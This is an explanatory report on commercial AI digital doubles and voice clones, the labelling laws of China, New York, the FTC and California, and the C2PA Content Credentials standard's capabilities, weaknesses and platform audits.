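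## A digital double that sells: Luo Yonghao's livestream and the rules on advertising

Steven Bartlett's and Casey Newton's clones read out stories and columns, but when a clone sells things, the audience can also lose money by trusting it. On 15 June 2025, a digital double of Luo Yonghao, one of China's best-known livestream sellers, presented electronics, food and other goods for more than six hours on Baidu's shopping platform.

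Luo founded the smartphone maker Smartisan and, according to TechNode (2025), took up livestream selling on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to pay off his debts. Livestream sellers talk through products, respond to comments and urge viewers to order during the stream. Luo's co-host, Xiao Mu, also appeared as a digital double, and CNBC's *AI avatars in China just proved they are better influencers* reported that the pair interacted with viewers in real time.

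### Did the double outsell the man?

Luo had debuted on the same platform in person a month earlier, which allows a rough comparison. The May figures come from the HKUST Li & Fung Supply Chain Institute (2025), a research centre in Hong Kong, and the June figures from TechNode.

| | Luo in person, May 2025 | Luo's double, 15 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 10.75 million | More than 13 million |
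| Sales | More than 50 million yuan | More than 55 million yuan ($7.66 million) |
| Sales per view | About 4.7 yuan | About 4.2 yuan |

The double sold about 10% more in total than the earlier stream but slightly less per view. Its stream also ran longer and went out three days before 18 June, the peak of a big annual shopping festival. SAYS's *These AI Avatars Made RM32.8 Million In A Single Stream* described the earlier stream's sales as "significantly lower", which overstates the gap. Webull, an investment app, carried a report that the two streams' combined sales passed 105 million yuan, which is consistent with the separate totals.

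The sales figure is gross merchandise value, the total value of orders, which usually includes orders that buyers later cancel or return. The 13 million figure is a count of views, so a person who left and came back is counted twice. The figures trace back to Baidu, which has an interest in showing that its avatars sell. They are good evidence that a famous presenter's double can hold an audience and take orders on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it sells better than he does.

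### Who wrote the words

According to Baidu, the software generated 97,000 words of product talk and more than 8,300 movements for the two doubles. Gelonghui's Chinese report, *羅永浩數字人百度電商首播成績亮眼* (2025), gives the first figure in Chinese characters, not words. Over six to seven hours, that is 230 to 270 characters a minute, about the pace of ordinary Mandarin speech, so the software seems to have written nearly everything the doubles said.

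The digital double drew on a store of product information. TechNode says the store held 13,000 items, but Gelonghui reports that the software consulted it 13,000 times, so its size is uncertain. According to AiNews, the double presented 133 products while Luo was absent. He or his staff may have checked the product information beforehand, but nobody could have approved the replies to viewers in advance.

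Baidu and Luo's team developed the double together. At a Baidu exhibition in November 2025, the company's founder, Robin Li, asked it what Luo would sell next. It answered that the direction would follow technology trends, "smartwatches, for instance", according to Deep News' *Robin Li Asks Luo Yonghao's Digital Avatar* (2025). That sounds like Luo's business plan, but a listener couldn't tell whether he had one.

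Press reports before and after the show called the hosts avatars, and Baidu publicised the stream as an achievement of its software. Neither TechNode nor Gelonghui mentions a notice on the screen, so it is unclear whether viewers who joined partway through were told that the hosts were avatars.

### What a presenter adds to a product description

A presenter who sells goods describes the product, demonstrates it and vouches for it. A double can describe a product as well as a person can, because the description comes from the manufacturer's data. It can't really demonstrate anything, since a picture of Luo eating noodles is not evidence of how they taste. Yet the double reportedly outsold him in categories including food.

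Viewers may trust Luo's recommendation of a phone because he has made phones, has probably held this one, and would damage his reputation by praising a bad one. His reputation is also at risk when the double makes the recommendation, since buyers who feel cheated will still blame him. But his experience with phones matters only if he tried this one himself, which the double can't show.

In advertising, it therefore matters whether the person has used the product as well as whether the words are their own. Luo could approve every sentence of a script about a phone he had never used. The words would be his in the ordinary sense, but his recommendation would not be based on any experience with the phone.

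### China's labels, in the picture and in the file

China's national labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven weeks after Luo's livestream. Four government bodies had published them in March along with a mandatory technical standard (Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025). AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) provides an English translation.

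The measures require two kinds of label. People can perceive "explicit" labels, such as a spoken notice or rhythmic signal in audio, or a notice on a video's opening screen or beside the player. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC*, these are required for content that might confuse or mislead the public. "Implicit" labels are data inside the file that mark the content as synthetic and include a reference number and the name of the company whose service made it. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

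A creator can ask the toolmaker for a copy without the explicit label. The toolmaker must first explain the creator's duty to label the content, then keep records for at least six months. Anyone who publishes synthetic content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The measures also forbid maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels.

Platforms have to check what users upload, and the wording of the notice depends on what they find:

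- If the file's data identify the content as synthetic, the notice has to make that clear.
- If the file has no such data but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the notice tells viewers that it might be.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds signs of AI generation, the notice describes the content as suspected.

Oddly, this means that a creator who honestly declares an unmarked file to be their own clone gets a less definite notice than someone whose file carries the mark. Platforms presumably can't verify a declaration, but few people would falsely declare their own genuine recording to be AI.

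Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports an official at China's internet regulator as saying that the data in the file record only the most recent platform, to hold down costs. The regulator also doesn't make detection compulsory, and relies on a mix of declarations and platforms' own checks.

### Digital hosts in live selling

A second set of rules, the State Administration for Market Regulation's measures on livestream commerce (*直播电商监督管理办法*, 2025), has applied directly to live selling since 1 February 2026. Yicai Global's *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector* reports that these are the first rules for the industry to cover AI hosts. Article 37 requires a business that sells through an AI-generated human figure to label it and keep reminding viewers throughout the show that AI made the figure, so a notice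 on the opening screen of a six-hour show wouldn't be enough.

Article 37 covers images and video of people, so its wording does not include a cloned voice in an audio-only sales stream. The general labelling measures still apply.

Whoever manages or uses the AI figure in the stream is responsible if it breaks the law, so the seller can't blame the software for a false claim. Sellers must also review their presentations before going live, and platforms must keep a recording for at least three years, so there is evidence of what the double said.

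Other parts of the measures are hard to apply to digital doubles. Sellers must correct a presenter's slips of the tongue on the spot, but the measures define a presenter as a natural person, so this duty doesn't clearly extend to a double that invents a product feature. The advance review is difficult to carry out properly when software composes the pitch as it goes.

The penalties are modest. A seller who leaves out the label first receives an order to correct it, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan follows only if the seller refuses or the case is serious. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of the value of the orders Luo's double took in one evening. The internet regulator can also suspend the service, which would probably worry a large seller more.

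Article 35 comes closest to addressing vouching. If a well-known person who isn't the merchant recommends a product in a livestream "in their own name or image", the recommendation generally counts as advertising, and the person takes on an endorser's duties. China's Advertising Law bars endorsers from recommending goods they haven't used. A double uses both the person's name and image, so a court could well treat Luo as the endorser of all 133 products and expect him to have tried each one. His lawyers could answer that the article covers only recommendations made by a natural person, and that software made these.

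More rules may follow, as China's internet regulator published a draft on digital humans in April 2026 and took comments until 6 May. The draft defines digital humans as virtual figures that use technologies such as graphics and AI to simulate human appearance, according to *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026). It covers figures operated by a live person as well as those run by software, and deals with personal rights, labels and safety assessments, according to Huang's *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a lawyers' guide for retailers. The regulator was still reviewing the comments at the last update by Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology law.

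### Does Luo's consent change anything?

In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines under which making or distributing a recognisable replica of someone's face or voice without consent infringes that person's rights, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). The livestream measures separately forbid sellers to use AI to impersonate others in promotions. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports that the internet regulator was already targeting fake public figures in sales streams and missing labels.

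Neither the labelling measures nor Article 37 makes an exception for a person who agreed to be copied, so Luo's authorised double would need the same notice as an invented salesman. The EU's rules would probably require a notice too, because their test is whether the content falsely appears authentic, regardless of permission.

### The American rules look at the endorsement

The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive advertising. Its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, don't contain a general duty to label AI, but they do require an endorsement to reflect the endorser's honest opinions or real experience. If an advert presents the endorser as a user of the product, the endorser must have used it. The endorser also has to disclose payment, or any other connection with the seller that would affect how much weight people give the recommendation.

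The Guides don't require an advert to use the endorser's exact words, as long as it doesn't distort their view. A creator who had worn a pair of headphones for a month, liked them and approved a script could probably let a digital double read it. If she had never worn them, the line "I use these every day" would be deceptive whether she or her double said it. An AI label wouldn't fix this, because viewers would still believe that the creator used the headphones.

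The Guides explain how the Commission interprets the law but aren't themselves binding. A separate Commission rule, in force since October 2024, bars businesses from creating testimonials, including celebrity ones, that materially misrepresent whether the person used the product. Knowing violations carry civil penalties.

Both the company behind the advert and the endorser can be liable. Holding creators liable is easiest to justify when they know what the advert claims. A creator who licenses a double and never sees the scripts could argue that she didn't know, but she has also given up her chance to object to them.

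### New York's law covers invented people only

On 9 June 2026, New York became the first US state to require a notice in adverts that use AI-generated actors. The law applies to any company whose adverts reach people in New York, wherever the company is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). The penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that an advert with a synthetic performer needs the notice even if it misleads no one.

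Luo's double would not need a notice under this law. Manatt's *New York Synthetic Performer Law* quotes the definition, which covers a digital asset that gives the impression of a human performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". A convincing copy of a well-known person is almost always recognisable. The definition also requires a visual or audiovisual performance, so a podcast advert that uses a recognisable cloned voice falls outside it on both counts.

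Consumers have more reason to trust a person they know, so the law exempts the copies whose recommendations influence them most. The exclusion makes some sense if the aim is to tell people that the woman in a skincare advert doesn't exist, since a notice that Luo "isn't real" would be false.

Whether the definition applies also depends on how recognisable the person is. Suppose a company scans an unknown employee and puts her double in an advert. Her friends would recognise her, but most viewers would take her for an anonymous actor, and the definition doesn't make clear whose recognition counts. Kelley Drye's *NY "Synthetic Performer" Law Goes into Effect* (2026) lists other unclear points, such as whether a synthetic figure in the background triggers the duty.

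New York is so far the only state with such a law, though ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* mentions a similar bill in California. Federal rules apply separately, and Loeb & Loeb advise advertisers to consider whether the New York notice also meets the Commission's requirements when a synthetic performer gives a testimonial.

| Situation | China | New York | Federal Trade Commission |
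|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised double of a famous person sells a product on video | Label, with continuing reminders in live selling | No notice under this law | No general AI label, but the endorsement must be honest |
| Invented person sells a product on video | Same label | Conspicuous notice | No testimonial from a user who doesn't exist |
| Authorised double claims to use a product the person never tried | Label, and possibly a breach of endorser's duties | No notice under this law | Deceptive |
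| Double made without consent | Unlawful even with a label | No notice under this law, though other laws may forbid the copy | Deceptive if it implies that the person endorses the product |

### Khaby Lame licenses his face, voice and manner

Luo's team helped build his double and ran the livestream with Baidu. In January 2026, a much bigger deal gave a company wider control over a creator's likeness. Khaby Lame, TikTok's most followed creator with more than 160 million followers, agreed to sell his company Step Distinctive to Hong Kong-based Rich Sparkle Holdings. Fortune (2026), citing a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, put the price at $975 million, all in shares.

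The deal authorises an AI "digital twin" that uses Lame's image, voice and behaviour to generate content in many languages, including "original" content and not just translations of his existing work. Rich Sparkle gets exclusive rights to his commercial activities, including endorsements, licensing and online sales, for at least 36 months, according to ARY News' *Khaby Lame sells his company for $975M* (2026).

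Lame became famous for silent videos in which he solved overcomplicated "life hacks" with a gesture and a deadpan look. A twin that gives sales talks in Spanish or Mandarin would depart from his own work much more than Luo's double did, since Luo already sold things by talking. Most followers have heard Lame speak so little that they can hardly judge whether a sales pitch sounds like him.

The IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service on intellectual property, reports that Rich Sparkle issued 75 million shares, so the headline price works out at $13 each. How much Lame actually receives depends on what the shares are worth when he can sell them. The buyer projects more than $4 billion in annual sales, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Digital Twins and the Right of Publicity*. That would average about $25 a year per follower, counting those who never buy anything.

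The shares also make Lame the majority shareholder, so he could replace directors who let the twin promote something he disliked. But that would be a slow way to stop a bad advert, and approving each script would use up much of the time the twin saves.

In a deal like this, the creator licenses their likeness to a company, the company takes a brand's brief, a model turns the brief into speech, and local partners may adapt it for other markets. Each step can change what the creator appears to recommend. A creator who wants to keep control would need contract terms that specify which products the double may not sell, who approves scripts, how quickly the company must withdraw a video, and what happens to the model when the licence ends.

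In many US states, the right of publicity lets people stop others from using their identity commercially. It mainly protects against uses they never agreed to, so it doesn't settle these questions for a creator in Lame's position, who has agreed and must rely largely on the contract.

### Why sellers want doubles, and who objects

Sellers mostly cite cost and hours as reasons for using digital hosts. China Internet Watch's *China's livestream boom just went fully digital* reports that Baidu's digital hosts cut operating costs by more than 80% and raised average sales value by 62%. These figures probably overstate the benefit, since merchants who did badly with a digital host are likely to have dropped it.

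A double can also work while its owner sleeps. The printer maker Brother claimed that its AI host sold $2,500 worth of printers in its first two hours, and that livestream sales had since risen 30%, according to *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts*. Printer buyers may well be better served by a host that knows the specifications and doesn't tire. *Digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce* (Fan, 2025) likewise presents doubles as a way to sell around the clock at lower cost.

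A licence can also earn creators money from audiences whose language they don't speak and from hours they couldn't work. Luo wrote after his double's debut that he was "a bit dazed". SAYS reported that his company's head of research named compliance as the biggest hurdle, which is believable given how many claims a double makes in six hours.

Critics worry first about jobs. Famous presenters can license their doubles, but the thousands of people who sell printers or lipstick to small audiences aren't well known enough to do that, and they compete directly with cheap synthetic hosts. Hill (2026), in *AI Clones Are Coming For The Influencer Economy*, reports a second concern, that creators could lose control over their likeness in exchange for the new income.

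Buyers have a different complaint. A viewer who sees "AI-generated" beside Luo's face learns that he isn't there, but not whether he chose the product or tried it. Sellers could easily add a line such as "Luo has used this product" or "Luo has not tried this product", though few brands would want to pay for the second, even if it was honest.

At the time of the report on Brother's host, Douyin didn't allow avatars from the vendor PLTFRM, and had been slower than shopping-focused platforms to accept AI salespeople. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the research office of China's Supreme People's Court, told Xinhua that "we cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception".

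## Content Credentials: can a file prove that a clone was authorised?

Viewers can't tell from an "AI-generated" notice beside Luo Yonghao's face whether he agreed to the copy, nor can they tell from YouTube's label or the EU's icon. Content Credentials, the main open standard for signed records stored with a file, can show that a named person signed a particular recording, which comes close to proving that she authorised it. But this only works if the owner of the voice adds her own signature, and social platforms have usually deleted these records on upload.

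The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It draws on two earlier projects, one started by Adobe and the other by the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The latest version, 2.4, dates from April 2026.

### How software builds the record

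The record, which engineers call a manifest, describes how software made or changed one file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) sets out its parts, and software puts them together in this order:

1. The program that makes the file writes statements about it, which C2PA calls assertions. They include the program's name, the time and the action it performed.
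2. The program runs the content through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Even a tiny change to the file gives a different string. Every standard record has exactly one such tie to the content, called a hard binding.
3. The program lists the statements, with a hash of each, in a structure called the claim.
4. The program signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold.
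5. The record goes inside the file, or into a separate file that the publisher can keep next to it or online.

Anyone with verification software can then check the file. The software recomputes the content's hash and compares it with the stored one. If the two match, the protected content has not changed since signing. The software also checks the signature, using the public key that pairs with the signer's private key, and checks whether a body on C2PA's trust list issued the signer's certificate.

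If someone changes the statement "made with AI" to "recorded by a microphone", the statement's hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger also updates the hash in the claim, the signature check fails, and the forger can't produce a new signature without the private key.

When a second program edits the file, it adds its own record, which points back to the earlier one. If a program that doesn't support the standard edits the file, it leaves a gap in this history. According to C2PA, the signer of the next record implicitly vouches for any changes made during the gap.

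### Getting a lost record back

Hard bindings are precise but fragile. If a website compresses a podcast to save bandwidth, the hash changes even though the sound hardly does. Many websites also discard the record itself when they process an upload.

C2PA's answer is a "soft binding", which identifies the sound instead of the exact file. It can be a hidden watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark can survive later changes to the file and carry a reference number, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). A fingerprint adds nothing to the recording, because software computes it from features of the sound, and near-copies give similar fingerprints. Verification software uses the watermark or fingerprint to search a database where the signer has stored a copy of the record.

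Young and her co-authors work at Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA. They recommend pairing a signed record with a watermark that leads back to it, and they don't consider fingerprints reliable enough for results shown to the public. Even with a good watermark, a compressed copy can't match the hash of the original file in the recovered record. A listener can learn that the copy came from a signed recording but can't use the hash to confirm that nobody has removed a sentence since.

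SynthID, Google DeepMind's hidden watermark, also works without a C2PA record. OpenAI now adds it to the images its tools generate because uploads, format changes and screenshots can destroy metadata. OpenAI has also used its own audio watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning system. A SynthID mark is evidence that a participating company's tool made or altered the content, but it doesn't identify the person who used the tool or the person whose voice the tool copied.

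### How the record shows that AI made the sound

The main marker of AI content is a field called the digital source type. Its values come from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. C2PA's examples are mostly about pictures, so the values below are those that seem to fit voice cloning best.

| Recording | Likely value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Clone reads a typed essay | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model made the whole thing |
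| Real take converted into a cleaner clone of the same voice | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model enhanced or corrected existing material |
| Real interview with a cloned introduction | compositeSynthetic | A mix with at least one AI-made part |
| Human trims a pause from any of these | humanEdits | A person made this change |

The record can also show which part of a file AI made or changed. One of C2PA's examples marks a vocal phrase that AI replaced between seconds 68 and 72 of a recording. A podcaster who repairs one sentence with AI could mark just that sentence, which is more useful than a label on the whole episode.

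Optional fields can name the model and give the degree of human oversight. Software can also list the model's inputs, which could include the script as the prompt and the voice sample as a reference, much as C2PA suggests for a picture that guides an image generator. Anyone could then compare the clone's words with the script. This wouldn't show who wrote the script, and none of the fields C2PA describes for AI content records whether the person whose voice the model copied gave consent.

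Audio support is good enough for most publishing. C2PA (2024) lists FLAC, MP3, WAV and the broadcast version of WAV. Version 1.3 added AIFF in 2023, and C2PA (2026) announced OGG Vorbis support in version 2.3. Most podcasts and audiobooks use one of these formats or could keep their credentials in a separate file. Phone calls are harder because the recipient gets sound but no file. Eric Adams's Mandarin robocalls could have carried a watermark, but not a record that New Yorkers could open.

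### Who signs, and for what

The signature in a C2PA record normally belongs to a product. Since version 2.0, C2PA has focused on identifying the hardware or software that made a file, and has removed references to people and organisations from the core standard. It summed this up in its 2024 slides as "The How not the Who". The European Commission takes a similar view of its own machine-readable marks.

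Typing "authorised by me" into the cloning software doesn't prove that a clone was authorised. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* separates statements that the signing product makes itself from those it gathers from elsewhere, and the signature doesn't confirm that the gathered ones are true. It would prove only that the sentence was in the record when the product signed it, and a fraudster could type the same sentence.

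C2PA refers questions about the identity of people and organisations to the Creator Assertions Working Group, a separate body that took over this work. The group's identity assertion is an extra signed statement inside the record. According to the group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), it lets someone prove control over a digital identity and use that identity to document their role in making the file. The group approved version 1.0 in September 2024.

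A publisher or news organisation can get such an identity by signing with its own certificate, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* suggests for large organisations. Version 1.1 of the specification added a route that suits individuals better, through a company called an identity claims aggregator. The aggregator checks things such as the author's website, social media accounts, official ID or professional accreditation, and signs a credential listing what it found.

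If the aggregator has done its job, the file shows that whoever controls the author's website and accounts attached their name to this exact recording. For a recording in the author's own voice, this evidence is about as strong as Melania Trump's announcement of her audiobook from her own account, and it can also travel with the file.

However, a person can consent to a recording without having a creative role in it, as when a retired footballer approves his clone's reading of a memoir that someone else recorded. The standard lets other groups define new types of statement, so someone could create one for "I agreed to this use of my voice". Until the makers of verification programs agree on a format for it, their programs may not show it clearly, or at all.

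### A signed essay

Suppose an author clones her voice with a company that supports Content Credentials, pastes in an essay she wrote and downloads the narration. The company's software signs a record showing that its model made the audio, and adds a watermark. She then trims a pause in an editing program that also supports the standard. She attaches her verified identity and a statement that she wrote the essay and approved the narration. Finally, she uploads the file to her own website and to a large platform.

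Each party can now check something different:

- The cloning company knows that its software made the audio, which account requested it and whether the customer passed its consent check. It can't tell who wrote the essay.
- The aggregator has confirmed that the author controls her website and accounts, but may never have heard the recording.
- The platform can verify both signatures, the AI marker and the fact that nobody has altered the protected parts of the file. It can't tell from the record that the voice is hers.
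- A listener who downloads the file from her website can check the same things, and can recognise that the name and the voice belong together. For the authorship of the essay, the listener has only her word.
- A listener who hears a copy without the record can verify nothing, unless the watermark survived and leads to a database that the listener's software can search.

Suppose a fraudster uses the same voice in a clip recommending an investment. If he gets a stolen recording past the company's consent check, the clip will carry a validly signed record, because the company's software did make it. If he uses a downloaded model instead, there may be no record at all.

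| | Author's essay | Fraudster's clip, same company | Fraudster's clip, downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marker | Present | Present, and identical | Probably absent |
| Signature of the cloning company | Valid | Valid | None |
| Author's verified identity | Present | Absent | Absent |
| After someone strips the record | Nothing to check except a watermark | Nothing to check except a watermark | Nothing to check |

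The honest essay and the fraudulent clip carry the same AI marker, so if YouTube attached its permanent label to every file with a C2PA record, both would get it. The only useful difference is that the essay's record also identifies the author. The fraudulent clip carries no warning that her identity is absent, so a listener has to know that she usually signs her work and notice that her signature is missing.

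The cloning company could help, because only it can link the voice to a consent check. It could add a signed statement that the voice's owner passed a live check on a given date. A fraudster who used an instant clone, for which a company may ask only for a ticked box, would lack that statement. The statement would be weaker evidence than the author's own signature, since she may have agreed to the clone without seeing the script, but she wouldn't have to do anything for each recording.

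### Why a missing record proves nothing

A listener who finds no record, and so no AI marker, can't tell from that whether a recording is fake or genuine. The program used may not support the standard, the recording may predate the standard, or a website may have removed the record. OpenAI gives a similar list for its own checking tool and warns that content with no detected signal could still have come from its products.

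*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that anyone can delete the record before posting a file, so the only way to deter deletion is to treat files without records as suspicious. But that would require nearly everyone to attach records, including people who make genuine recordings with a cheap microphone. In its explainer, C2PA says it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system, and its answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials begins "Maybe".

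An individual author can do better than the system as a whole by signing every recording and telling her followers that she does. An unsigned clip should then make them wary, but they would still need to look for the original on her website, because the clip might be her own recording, shared through an app that deleted the signature.

### What happened when people uploaded marked files

Journalists and researchers have tested several times whether platforms keep and display these records. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), a reporter confirmed that a video from Sora, OpenAI's video app, had Content Credentials, then posted it to eight social platforms in October 2025. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, which appeared in the expanded description.

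The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that it had shared 516 posts of AI images and videos across five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read the C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

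Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. Most platforms had improved, but the best still missed a third. IPTC found that this was because companies wrote and read AI markers in different formats. Meta's AI tool put its marker in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put theirs in C2PA records. Instagram seemed to read only the photo metadata and LinkedIn only the C2PA records. Pinterest read both, but couldn't handle Google's more complex C2PA records.

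The most thorough test so far took place on 21 September 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They detected machine-readable signals in all but two of the files. They then uploaded the files to four platforms from an empty account, waited 24 hours and counted the labels.

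| Test | What they uploaded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video to 8 platforms | No platform kept the record; 1 gave a notice |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 33% labelled |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos to 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to 4 platforms | 61% labelled: Instagram 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 |

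Labelling has clearly improved, most of all on Instagram, but these figures don't show a reliable trend because the testers used different tools and platforms. Results are also inconsistent. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March, according to the IPTC, but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test. Platforms labelled all seven uploads of files from Google's Gemini.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still find. This probably means that watermarks such as SynthID survived but the signed records did not. Only TikTok consistently wrote a new C2PA marker into the files it labelled.

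Platforms delete the metadata containing the author's signature, which would distinguish an authorised clone from a fraudulent one. The watermark that remains shows only that AI was used, which is true of both.

These tests also slightly overstate how well the system works, because nobody had tried to hide anything. The same team collected posts about topics such as war and elections, checked 400 by hand and identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. All four tests used images and video, and none included an identity assertion. Rijsbosch and colleagues also left YouTube's notices about synthetic audio out of their count. It is therefore unknown how a podcast app would treat the author's signed essay.

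### Objections to the standard, and C2PA's replies

C2PA acknowledges that people can remove a file's Content Credentials, and relies on soft bindings, such as watermarks, to recover them. Recovery needs a watermark that survives, a public database and a platform that searches it. Young and colleagues warn that opening watermark detectors to everyone lets attackers test altered copies until one goes undetected. They recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks, before companies make detectors public.

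A Content Credentials record that names its author could harm someone who writes under a pen name or criticises a government. C2PA makes identity optional. Someone who uses the file as an ingredient in a new one can also remove certain statements, but the new record must show that something is missing and keep the history of actions. C2PA also advises toolmakers to get consent before they store someone's prompt, which for a cloned narration could be an entire unpublished script. These protections are sensible, but although a pseudonymous author can prove to followers that the same account signed each recording, she can't use her legal identity to show that the voice is hers.

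C2PA argues that organisations of any size can adopt its specifications because they are royalty-free and open-source software exists. That mostly answers the objection about cost for companies that make software. An author has little to build, but she depends on her cloning service, editing program and aggregator all supporting the standard, and her signature can be lost if one of them doesn't.

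Verification programs can give wrong or conflicting answers. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the security of the Content Credentials standard and concluded that it doesn't meet its own security goals. They found that attackers could replace the timestamp without detection, and that some camera files leave the location data unprotected, so anyone can change it. A photographer also showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved verification program still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid.

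C2PA makes checks for revoked certificates optional for privacy reasons. Golaszewski's team argues that published lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids them. If a fraudster stole a cloning company's or aggregator's key, whether the check was run could matter a great deal to the people whose voices he copied.

Records can also stop working. C2PA promises that a signature with a trusted timestamp stays checkable indefinitely, but an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. This matters for a memoir, which should remain verifiable for decades. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3, but the team reports that version 2.4 addressed none of the rest.

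These faults are fixable, and most would take some skill to exploit. Fraudsters currently have much easier options, such as posting a clip with no record. Misunderstanding is probably the bigger danger for listeners. C2PA's explainer describes a badge indicating that the file and its history are "authentic and intact". The fraudster's clip from the legitimate cloning company would qualify for that badge, and many people would take "authentic" to mean that the author was really speaking. C2PA states elsewhere that a valid record doesn't make the content true, but few listeners will read its specifications.

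An identity claim signed by an aggregator is only as reliable as the aggregator. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that anyone can create a self-issued identifier and use it to claim to be somebody else. The Initiative's software therefore trusts only aggregators that an app's developer has put on an approved list. This stops the crudest impersonation, but because each developer chooses which aggregators to approve, two apps could disagree about the same file.

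Yakoa (2025), a company that has proposed extensions to the specification, points out that the aggregator confirms who the person is, but the person certifies their own role, so that statement "merits limited trust". This matters less for a self-clone than for a disputed photograph, because the author is the right person to say whether she approved a recording of her own voice. A different person with the same name is a harder problem, because he could honestly pass an identity check, and a listener would have to look at the website or account behind the name to notice.

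### California's rules for platforms

California will soon require platforms to do some of what the audits found missing. AB 853, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, moved the start of the state's AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). Since then, the Act has required companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for checking whether those systems made or altered an image, video or audio file.

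As enacted, California Legislature's *AB 853* requires large online platforms, from 1 January 2027, to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications, a description that C2PA's standard seems to fit. The other two main duties, according to LexBlog, are to tell users when such data shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera or recorder captured it, and to let users inspect the data easily. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the data may appear on another company's website or app. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*.

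A platform can't show users a record it has deleted, so the law should at least discourage deletion on upload. The law is narrower than its sponsors first wanted, because amendments in September 2025 removed several of the duties for platforms, according to a California Legislature analysis (2025). It is also unclear whether an audiobook shop or a podcast app would count as a large online platform.

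Under a separate rule that applies from the same date, websites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly provide one that fails to place the marks the Act requires. This could affect downloadable voice-cloning models such as those from Mistral and the Qwen team, but it would not affect a fraudster who already has a copy.

The inspection duty covers "system provenance data", which refers to the tool or device that made the content. A platform could probably comply by showing that AI made the author's essay and which company's software did it, without showing the identity assertion that names her. Listeners in California would then see the same information for her essay as for the fraudster's clip.

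## What experiments show when creators disclose

California's rules for platforms could put an AI label on an author's cloned reading of her own essay even if she doesn't add one. Researchers have tested the effects of such labels on text, faces, videos, songs and synthetic voices, but they have hardly studied the case closest to hers, in which creators present clones of themselves to their own audiences.

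### Admitting AI use lowers trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every one, people trusted a person or firm less after learning that it had used AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less for grading with AI, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Participants also included hiring managers and legal analysts, and one task involved a job applicant who admitted to writing a cover letter with AI.

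Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when the disclosure used gentler wording, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. Trust also fell among people who used AI often, and a favourable view of technology shrank the effect only slightly, they report in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025). They suggest that work done with AI seems less legitimate because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking.

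Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector. Creators who disclose therefore lose less trust than those who are exposed, but more than those whose AI use is never discovered.

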